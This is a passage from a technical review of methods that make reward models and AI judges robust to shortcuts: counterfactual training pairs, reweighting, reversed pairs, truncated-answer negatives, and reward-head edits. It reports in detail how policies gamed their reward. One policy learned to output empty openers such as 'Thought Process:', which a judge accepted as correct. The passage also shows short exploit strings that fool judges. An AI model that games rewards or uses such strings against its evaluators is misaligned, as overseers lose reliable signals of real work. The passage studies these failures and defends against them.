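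A more direct test is reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of RewardBench items while trying to keep their meaning. The changes include stray punctuation, typos, paraphrases and irrelevant text. The original data weren't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from its description. In the pairwise setting, accuracy was 59.97% after ordinary training, 64.68% with RRM and 72.71% with Crome. Part of that lead reflects Crome's higher accuracy before the changes. Relative to RewardBench, its accuracy fell by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so it was only slightly less sensitive to the changes. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome scored 74.02%, slightly below ordinary training (74.55%) and RRM (75.20%). A model that stops using a shortcut that works in the original data should lose a little accuracy there, though the added data could also have caused the drop.

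Srivastava and colleagues then used the pairwise models for best-of-n selection. Gemma-2-9B wrote several answers to each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties both times, so its win rate rose because there were fewer ties. GPT-4 may also share some of the biases that Crome is supposed to remove.

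On harmful prompts, selection made all three models' results worse. The share of picked answers that went along with a harmful request was:

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome slowed the rise but didn't stop it. When choosing among 32 answers, the three models picked refusals to harmless requests about equally often, between 5.8% and 6.3% of the time.

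In an ablation of the tie pairs, the version of Crome trained only on edits (improvements and degradations) did worst of all versions on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Tie pairs with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while those that kept the original question gave the best average on reWordBench. The latter result fits the concern that a model can learn to ignore style only in irrelevant answers.

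### Giving style-sensitive pairs less weight

A developer can also leave the training pairs as they are and reduce the influence of those that teach a shortcut. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to find these pairs. Before training, a program makes several plainer versions of each chosen answer. It removes bold text, headings and bullet points, neutralises confident or flattering phrases, and cuts repetition. Stricter rules protect the numbers, equations and working code in technical answers.

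During training, the current reward model computes the margin over the rejected answer for the original chosen answer and for each plainer version. The sensitivity $s$ of a pair is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for every version that loses to the rejected answer. The pair's weight in the loss is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

For example, if removing bullet points lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.9, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the margin drops to −0.1, the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1. The reward model learns little from that pair, because the model's preference depended on the formatting.

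Liu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons contain misleading surface cues. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The 4B model got 91.1% of the easy comparisons right, so it still depended heavily on style.

Two ablations by Liu and colleagues bear on synthetic data more generally. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 69.0% with ordinary training, 66.4% with weights computed once before training, and 73.1% with weights updated throughout. Which pairs teach a shortcut therefore seems to depend on what the reward model has already learned. In the other ablation, using the plainer answers as additional chosen answers, as well as to set the weights, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 with a higher weight on the new pairs. The differences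 are small, and the new pairs contained good answers in a plainer style rather than planted defects.

DynaCF in its present form would do little about the padded pairs in the two-feature example, because it shortens a chosen answer only if that answer is much longer than the rejected one, and here the rejected answer is longer. It also edits only chosen answers, so it doesn't test for traces of the generator in rejected ones. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation.

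### Using a rejected answer where it is right

Many rejected answers are bad only as replies to a particular question. In the earlier Denver example, the answer about pasta is wrong for someone who asks for the boiling point but right for someone who asks why pasta takes longer to cook. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* that training data should include both cases, so that the same two answers appear as a pair under each prompt, with the preference reversed.

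This removes the benefit of any shortcut that depends on the answer alone. Split the score into a part $g(x, y)$ that depends on the prompt and the answer together and a part $h(y)$ that depends only on the answer. If answer $A$ is right for prompt $x_1$ and answer $B$ for prompt $x_2$, the two margins are

$$m_1 = g(x_1, A) - g(x_1, B) + \big[h(A) - h(B)\big]$$

$$m_2 = g(x_2, B) - g(x_2, A) - \big[h(A) - h(B)\big]$$

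Penalizing $B$ for its length or style raises the first margin and lowers the second by the same amount, so the reward model can raise both only by taking the prompt into account.

For example, the padded Denver answer would be the better reply if the user had also asked for a fact about the city, since it would answer three parts and the original only two. The margin for that new pair is $a + 1.2\,b$. A reward model with $a = 4$ and $b = -1.67$ gives both the old and the new pair a margin of 2, and it also scores the good answer 1.5 higher than the one without the reason. It still penalizes length, but correctness now outweighs the penalty.

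Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a policy, Qwen3-4B, using DPO, which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. The policy answered prompts that set checkable requirements, such as a certain number of bullet points. When an answer missed some requirements, the policy corrected it with a hint from a stronger model. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs, in which the correction was the chosen answer. For failed answers that were otherwise sound, the stronger model wrote a new prompt that the failed answer did satisfy. After checks, 282 of these reversed pairs remained, with the failed answer as the chosen one.

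DPO has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made an answer than it was under the starting model. Wang and colleagues used it to rank the answers in 146 held-out cases:

| Training pairs | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
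| With 282 mechanically reversed requirements | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| With 282 reversed pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

Ordinary pairs taught the policy to reject the failed answers almost everywhere, including where they were right. Reversed pairs moved it from a strong wrong preference to near indifference, with an average margin of only 0.011 under the new prompts. Three human annotators checked each of 200 held-out cases without seeing the intended labels, and their majority agreed with the reversed label in 99% of them. Training on ordinary pairs alone also raised the average answer length on an instruction-following benchmark from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens. With reversed pairs the average was 2,565, which suggests that the one-sided data had also encouraged longer answers.

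This kind of reversal suits answers with the wrong format, language or topic. Wang and colleagues exclude factual, mathematical and logical errors, invented claims, unsafe text and incomplete answers, because no honest prompt would make them right. The method therefore can't be used on a Denver answer that says 91 °C or cites an invented book. The experiment concerns a policy's implicit reward, so it doesn't show how much reversed pairs would help a separate reward model.

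Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tie the score to the prompt without using flawed answers. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and use its error as an extra signal when training the reward model. The error should be small when an answer stays on the subject and larger when it contains padding or flattery. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83% with Gemma-2-9B. The decoder scored an original answer above a version with altered style 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. It would probably score the Denver answers with 95 °C and 91 °C almost the same, since the question is as easy to recover from one as from the other.

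## Does training on truncated answers stop reward for empty ones?

Most of the planted defects described so far are ones that developers expected a policy to exploit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from one that a policy had already exploited to earn rewards for empty answers. They cut good answers down to their first sentence and trained a judge model to reject the truncated versions. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty answers in their tests, but a similar judge trained without the truncated answers rejected most of them too.

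### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received each question with the smaller model's answer and a reference answer, and had to output "yes" if the two final answers matched and "no" otherwise. The smaller model earned a reward for every "yes".

During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When it then answered 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were only the words "Thought Process:" and another 3% were only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

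If a genuine attempt earns the reward with probability $p$ and an empty answer earns it with probability $q$, the policy gains by stopping early when $q > p$. In later tests, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 87.8% of the competition problems in MATH. A policy would have to solve almost nine in ten of them to earn as much reward from genuine attempts. Even a small $q$ can matter on hard questions. If the judge accepts 5% of empty answers and the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, an empty answer earns five times as much reward on average.

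In theory, the policy should not have collapsed like this. At the optimum of the training objective given in the first section, the policy's probability of giving an answer is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the starting model $\pi_0$. If that model wrote 300 correct answers for every accepted empty one, the trained policy would do so too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that a policy should therefore inherit its exploits from the starting model. But real training does not treat each question separately. A correct answer usually fits one question, while the same opener fits all of them, so rewards from thousands of questions can reinforce the same few words. The paper finds that this sharing across prompts can either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

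### Twenty thousand first sentences

Zhao and colleagues made the flawed answers by sampling 20,000 questions, having GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and keeping only the first sentence of each solution. A typical result is "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." They labelled all 20,000 of these sentences as wrong answers.

The label is right only if the first sentence doesn't contain the answer. The Denver answer from earlier begins with "Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver", which would be correct if the question asked only for the temperature. Asking for step-by-step solutions makes such cases less likely, because they usually begin with an introduction.

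The researchers added the truncated answers to 160,000 ordinary examples from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In the ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled them. The policy had fooled this same judge, but here the judge was labelling genuine attempts.

The training examples are single answers with a verdict, not pairs. Let $F$ be the model's internal score for the word "no" minus its score for "yes". If these are the only two possible outputs, the loss for an answer labelled wrong is

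$$L = -\log \sigma(F)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the margin, so a truncated answer that the judge already rejects with confidence has little effect on training, just as an easy pair does.

Zhao and colleagues trained two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data and named them Master-RM. They then tested many judges on ten empty answers that were not in the training data: a blank space, three punctuation marks, two generic openers, and the word "solution" in four languages. The test questions came from five datasets, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning.

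### How much did the truncated answers add?

The false positive rate in the table is the share of empty answers that a judge accepts as correct. The worst case is the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one dataset. NaturalReasoning is one of the general reasoning datasets.

| Judge | Average, all datasets | Worst case | Average, NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 76.6% |
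| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 2.6% |
| Su and colleagues' judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| The two Master-RMs | 0.1% and 0.8% | 2.9% and 5.4% | 0.7% and 3.6% |

The judge by Su and colleagues is a much better control for the Master-RMs than the general-purpose models are. Those models are now old, and the Master-RMs look like a major advance beside them. The judge was trained with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, prompt and 160,000 ordinary examples as the smaller Master-RM, but without truncated answers. It comes from a separate training run, so the match isn't perfect.

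This control accepted almost no empty answers on the three mathematics datasets, so most of the fall from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 12.6% came from ordinary training in comparing answers, and perhaps from the different prompt. Training on truncated answers could lower the average by at most one more percentage point.

They made more difference on NaturalReasoning, where reference answers are often long and harder to compare. The control accepted one kind of empty answer 11.5% of the time and three others about 9% to 11%. Both Master-RMs brought the full-sentence opener down from 8.8% to 0%, which makes sense because it closely resembles the truncated answers. The effect on other empty answers was less consistent. One of the Master-RMs did worse than the control on five of the ten empty answers, including all three non-English words. It accepted one of these words 5.4% of the time, compared with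 0.2% for the control.

The extra training did not make the judge noticeably worse at assessing ordinary answers. On 500 answers, the smaller Master-RM agreed with the majority verdict of five human annotators, who were also authors of the paper, with a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the control. High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't ensure that a judge rejects empty ones, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a kappa of 0.88 but accepted two thirds of the empty answers.

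Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own solution, not the policy's, with the reference answer. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where a judge may need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. For mathematics, removing the question takes much less work than retraining.

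Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was less reliable. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The truncated answers also don't cover the subtler omission described earlier, in which an answer contains full working but no final answer. When Yu and colleagues removed a program that checked part of their judge's work, the share of such answers that the judge wrongly credited rose from 11.5% to 15.1%, although its accuracy on regular answers hardly changed.

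### A wider set of empty answers

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested the smaller Master-RM and the control on a much larger, automatically generated set of short, empty answers. They counted a question as failed if the judge accepted any of these answers, so the rates below are higher than the rate for a typical empty answer.

| Dataset | Control, ten openers | Master-RM, ten openers | Control, wider set | Master-RM, wider set |
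|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

Master-RM removed nearly all of the few remaining errors on the original ten answers, but it was almost as vulnerable as the control on the wider set. The 1.1-point gap between them on MATH is small, though probably not due to chance, since it was measured on about 11,400 questions. Li and colleagues had found the new answers using other judges, so a search aimed at Master-RM and the control might have found more failures.

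Master-RM and the control accepted no wrong answers in a more realistic test, in which the same short texts followed a wrong solution instead of replacing it. The test used 50 questions from each dataset. Omni-Judge, a specialised judge for mathematics, failed on 58.1% of the questions. The remaining weakness of the first two judges thus seems to concern answers that contain almost nothing but these short texts.

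### Variety and number

Li and colleagues then used the answers they had found automatically as negatives to train other judges. They trained each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were split roughly equally among empty answers, realistic wrong answers, and empty answers placed inside a plausible solution.

Success on known defects can be misleading. After training, Omni-Judge's failure rate on the training negatives fell from 99.1% to 0%, but its failure rate on empty answers found with other model families rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. Most of the training negatives belonged to a few types. When the researchers sampled nine types equally often from the same 265 negatives, the failure rate on the empty answers from other model families fell to 10.0%.

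They also varied how many different negatives they used, keeping the total number of training examples the same:

| Negatives used to train Omni-Judge | Failures on unfamiliar answers | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5, each of a different type | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering nine types | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread across types | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, of which most came from two types | 99.9% | 100% |
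| The 10 that had fooled the most judgements | 98.2% | 100% |

Ten varied negatives worked far better than fifty dominated by two types, and better than the ten most effective ones. The training sets in the last two rows gave much worse results than no extra training. The judge may have learned to recognise a few bad strings and approve other short answers, since many of the correct examples were also short. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

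Balancing the types of negatives made little difference for the other two judges, one of which was the control from the earlier comparison. Their failure rates on unfamiliar answers stayed below 1% with or without balancing. Their pools of negatives were already more balanced, which may explain why the effect was so small.

Li and colleagues also trained Omni-Judge on ten hand-picked openers, which left a failure rate of 15.0%. They present this as the Master-RM method, but Zhao and colleagues used those openers only for testing, so the result is not evidence about training on truncated answers.

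### Training a policy against the new judge

Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against Master-RM. In *Master RM*, sarosavo, the Hugging Face account that released the judge, provides scripts for such training but no results. Su and colleagues had already used the control, a judge trained without truncated answers, as a reward, and their policies' accuracy improved by up to 8.0%. Such a judge could therefore be a useful reward, but it is unknown whether Master-RM would be a better one.

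Li and colleagues did train policies, but with a different judge and different negatives. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, on 500 problems at a time. The judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, either in its original form or trained on the mixture of 10,000 examples ("hardened"). Its training negatives included exploits the researchers had found by searching, so the experiment does not test defects designed in advance.

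They ran each combination ten times and called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted, median run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
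| All answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Runs ending in very short answers | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between three collapses and none could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21). The number of wrong answers accepted per run is stronger evidence, and it differs clearly on both datasets. The accuracy figures are rough, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it.

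Of the wrong answers the original judge accepted, 88% were completely empty. Across 20 runs with each judge, their number fell from 11,594 with the original to 74 with the hardened one. The hardened judge had trained on short strings but not on empty ones, so the drop suggests that its training transferred somewhat to empty answers.

In three of the 20 runs with the hardened judge, the policy still ended up giving very short answers, even though the judge rarely rewarded them. These runs don't count as collapsed under the researchers' definition, but that doesn't make the policy any more useful.

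The experiment also lacks the kind of control that changed the interpretation of the Master-RM results. The hardened judge was trained on thousands of correct answers, more than a thousand realistic wrong ones, and the discovered exploits. A judge trained only on the correct and realistic wrong answers might also have prevented some of the collapses. A larger policy needed the protection less. Three runs on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge produced between 96 and 191 accepted wrong answers each, so none of them collapsed.

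### Why a test on fixed answers can mislead

In two further experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge's score on a fixed set of empty answers was a poor predictor of what happened in training. Omni-Judge failed on nearly every mathematics question in their wider test, yet the small policy trained against it did not collapse, because it never produced the strings that Omni-Judge wrongly accepted. General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning, failed on less than 4% of questions in every dataset, but all five policies trained against it collapsed. When an answer broke off before its conclusion, General-Verifier wrote a conclusion itself and then approved it.

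The low score for General-Verifier may be partly a measurement problem. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank answer to 53.4% of GSM8K problems and 66.8% of MATH problems. Li and colleagues tested the same ten openers and recorded a 0% acceptance rate on both datasets. But their main method reads only the first word of the judge's output as the verdict, so it could miss the verdict of a judge that reasons first.

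A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also an imperfect guide to how well it works as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against successive versions of one judge and found that the most accurate version was not necessarily the best reward. Counting the errors a correction removes is not enough either. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two corrections that removed the same number of a checking program's errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

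## Does training on padding, vagueness, hedging and false authority remove a reward model's preference for them?

The effect differs by defect. In published tests, training on synthetic flawed answers brought reward models' preference for jargon down to about the human level and halved their preference for vague answers. It reduced the preference for padding by less, and raised accuracy on false authority by only a few points. Hedging is different because many reward models already penalise it too much.

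### Five features, compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of an answer:

- **Length:** more words without more information
- **Structure:** lists in place of ordinary prose
- **Jargon:** technical terms that the question doesn't call for
- **Flattery:** praising the user or echoing the user's opinion
- **Vagueness:** touching on many aspects without saying anything specific about them

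To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it from the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both answers in a pair had GPT-4o's style. They made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. For vagueness, they judged the pairs themselves because the questions were about language research.

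They then tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Like people, they chose the list almost 90% of the time, and they chose the flattering answer somewhat less often than people did. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

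All four reward models had trained on a collection that includes OffsetBias, whose rejected answers are deliberately long. The models still favoured longer answers, so a modest share of long rejected answers in a large mixture was not enough to remove the preference.

### What retraining changed

To make the new training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the original data for pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged.

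Adding a flaw to the rejected answer makes a wrong label unlikely, but it also weakens the training signal. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and gives vagueness a bonus of 0.8. Making the rejected answer vague leaves a margin of 1.2 and a gradient weight of 0.23. Pairing the chosen answer with a vague copy of itself would instead give a margin of −0.8 and a weight of 0.69, three times as large. Training can also widen the 1.2-point margin by increasing the reward for whatever already made the chosen answer better, without changing the vagueness bonus.

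The researchers retrained each reward model on one feature at a time, using 1,000 such pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon (plus 250 ordinary pairs), and 500 for flattery. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the models preferred it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
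| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

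The jargon result looks like a complete success, because the retrained models preferred jargon in about 21.7% of pairs and people did in 20.9%. But equal rates don't mean that the models and the people liked jargon in the same answers. If a model prefers the jargon version in a share $s$ of pairs, people prefer it in a share $h$, and the two sets of choices are unrelated, they disagree in a share

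$$s(1-h) + h(1-s)$$

With $h = 0.209$, lowering $s$ from 0.475 to 0.217 reduces this from 48.5% to 33.5%. The lower rate alone would account for 15 of the 17 points. The reward models seem to have learned to penalize jargon in general, but to have learned little about when it helps. The same calculation for length predicts a drop of 5 points, close to the measured 3.4.

Training against a preference that isn't excessive can leave a reward model with a weaker preference than people have. For structure, the models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and training pushed them below the human rate. They already preferred flattery less often than people did, and their rate fell further. Whether the drop for flattery is harmful depends on whether human judges' taste for it is a good standard. A developer who considers that taste a weakness might welcome the change.

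General accuracy, as measured by RewardBench, stayed about the same after training on a single feature. It fell by about 0.9% on average after training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs each. The combined training reduced disagreement by 3.6 points for length and 15.1 points for jargon, nearly as much as separate training did. It reduced disagreement by 17.9 points for vagueness, somewhat less than separate training did.

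These flattery pairs cover tone and opinions, but not the more serious problem of favoring a user's wrong answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that five reward models could get right and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't remove this tendency by editing the models' internal representations without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

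### Padding in newer reward models

The four models in the length test are from 2024. Several newer ones have the opposite bias, so training them on padded rejected answers could make them worse.

Fein and colleagues found a correction that works in both cases. They took the reward model's internal representation $h$ of each wordy correct solution and each concise one, and subtracted the average for concise solutions from the average for wordy ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. Before scoring a new answer, they removed the part of its representation that lies along this direction:

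$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method uses synthetic answers but labels neither version as bad, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias. For the older model that favoured length, the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a test with 64 candidate answers per question, the average size of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

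### Legal answers with one planted defect

RewardHackBench, the test set from *HARVE*, covers defects that matter in professional advice. It has 1,203 pairs of a good and a flawed answer, sorted into 13 types of defect under five headings:

- **False authority:** invented sources, heavy legal language, or real citations that don't support the claim
- **Broken reasoning:** a missing part of a legal test, or a burden of proof placed on the wrong party
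- **Sycophancy:** reasoning bent towards what the user wants, disclaimers in place of an answer, or needed caveats removed
- **Off-topic answers:** good replies to a different question
- **Style over substance:** polished replies with errors

The first three headings contain 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini inserted one defect into each answer to make the flawed version, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The good and flawed answers are almost the same length on average. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar.

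The table shows how often each of eight reward models preferred the good answer, for four of the defects and overall. Chance is 50%.

| Reward model | Invented sources | Unsupportive citations | Disclaimers replace answer | Caveats removed | All 13 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 34% | 46% | 83% | 71% | 68% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 94% | 96% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 44% | 54% | 99% | 21% | 74% |
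| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 85% | 66% | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 90% | 76% | 99% | 57% | 71% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 84% | 76% | 93% | 40% | 72% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 85% | 72% | 96% | 63% | 84% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 98% | 79% | 80% | 77% | 80% |

No defect leads every model to prefer the flawed answer, and the overall score is a poor guide to individual results. Two models usually preferred answers with invented sources, while the largest model almost never did.

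The researchers tried two remedies, both using the same 157 training pairs (20% of the 784). One was ordinary fine-tuning, in which they mixed each flawed pair with three or five general preference pairs. The other, which gives the paper its name, edits the reward head. This final scoring layer computes the reward $r = w \cdot h$ from its weights $w$ and input $h$.

For each reward model, the researchers picked the three or four professional defects it handled worst. Within each defect, they took the pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the shift in $h$ from the good answer to the flawed one. They then subtracted from $w$ the part that lies along these directions:

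$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For any direction $v$ in that space, $w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)\, w \cdot v$. At $\alpha = 1$ the score ignores the defect's direction, which is the same operation as the wordiness correction by Fein and colleagues. Above 1, it penalises that direction. The researchers chose a value for each model, and all eight values were above 1, from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, a shift that used to add 0.4 to the score subtracts 0.6. So this method, like one-sided training data, can overcorrect.

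These are the average results for the eight reward models, with five general pairs for every flawed one in the fine-tuning:

| Test pairs | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects targeted by the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| All other defects | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| False authority | 75.1% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| Broken reasoning | 79.5% | 81.2% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | 76.8% | 83.2% | 90.2% |
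| Off-topic answers | 66.8% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Style over substance | 79.8% | 81.0% | 78.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the targeted defects by about 7 points and on the others by about 2. The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points for editing on the targeted defects, but its results for the individual models average 24.0. It also reports that editing improved every model on the other defects, but its table shows small losses for three of the eight models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, editing raised average accuracy from 56.4% to 61.7%, compared with 57.0% after fine-tuning. The researchers chose $\alpha$ partly based on RM-Bench scores, so this isn't an independent test.

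### Does the amount of data explain the gap?

The fine-tuning data had only 18 to 20 pairs for each of the eight professional defects, 157 in total, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 pairs for a single feature. The learning rate was also a quarter of theirs. The reward head stayed frozen, so fine-tuning could change only the representations below it.

But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. With the same pairs and settings, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the targeted defects by 16.6 points for RM-Mistral but only 1.8 for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2. On false authority, fine-tuning beat editing for three of the eight models, including RM-Mistral, which reached 95.0% with fine-tuning and 88.4% with editing. Twenty examples per defect can evidently be enough for some models, and others may have needed a higher learning rate or longer training.

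The comparison also gives editing an advantage. The researchers tuned the edit's strength for each model and aimed it at that model's worst defects, while the fine-tuning used one fixed recipe and covered all eight defects, including those a model already handled well. Changing the mixture from three general pairs per flawed pair to five increased the average gain from 5.7 to 7.3 points without adding any flawed pairs. This could mean the models needed more training steps, though the extra general data may have helped in some other way.

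The paper's results support editing when a developer has about twenty examples of a defect. They don't show how editing would compare with fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Varying the number of flawed pairs would answer that question, but the paper doesn't do this.

### Hedging cuts both ways

As the Denver answer showed, only some hedges are needless, so a reward model that learns to penalize hedging in general will score some accurate answers too low.

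Reward models' bias against hedging is well documented. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements had an average reward of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In human preference data, annotators also disfavoured expressions of doubt but didn't favour expressions of certainty, so part of the problem comes from the people whose choices reward models learn to predict.

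Even data with perfect labels can teach a dislike of hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Suppose that a training pair combines a hedged and an unhedged answer at random from these groups, and exactly one of them is correct. The unhedged answer is the correct one with probability

$$\frac{0.598 \times 0.640}{0.598 \times 0.640 + 0.360 \times 0.402} \approx 0.73$$

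According to the formula for wrong labels given earlier, the best penalty for the hedge is about 1 point if the reward model has no other information. This penalty improves the model's accuracy on the training pairs, but it also rewards the policy for dropping the hedge and keeping the error. Hedges were already a poor sign of error, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in the study had none.

RewardHackBench tests reward models on answers that hedge too much and answers that hedge too little. In the first type, disclaimers replace the legal advice. In the second, GPT-5-mini removed words such as "likely" and "generally" and presented uncertain conclusions as certain. GRM-Llama-3.2 rejected the disclaimers in 99% of pairs but preferred the careful answer to the overconfident one in only 21%. A developer who tested only for excessive disclaimers would have ranked it among the best. Across the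 eight models, the two rates have a correlation of −0.70. A general tendency to score caveats low would produce this pattern, but eight models are too few for a firm conclusion.

Training pairs that penalize only needless hedges would probably raise the 99% and lower the 21%. The targeted defects for all eight models included removed caveats, which may explain part of the improvement under the sycophancy heading. The training data for that heading also included excessive disclaimers as a defect, so not all the pairs favored more caveats.

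Fein and colleagues also applied their representation edit to hedging. They built the direction from pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". After the edit, the reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

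### Training on stated confidence

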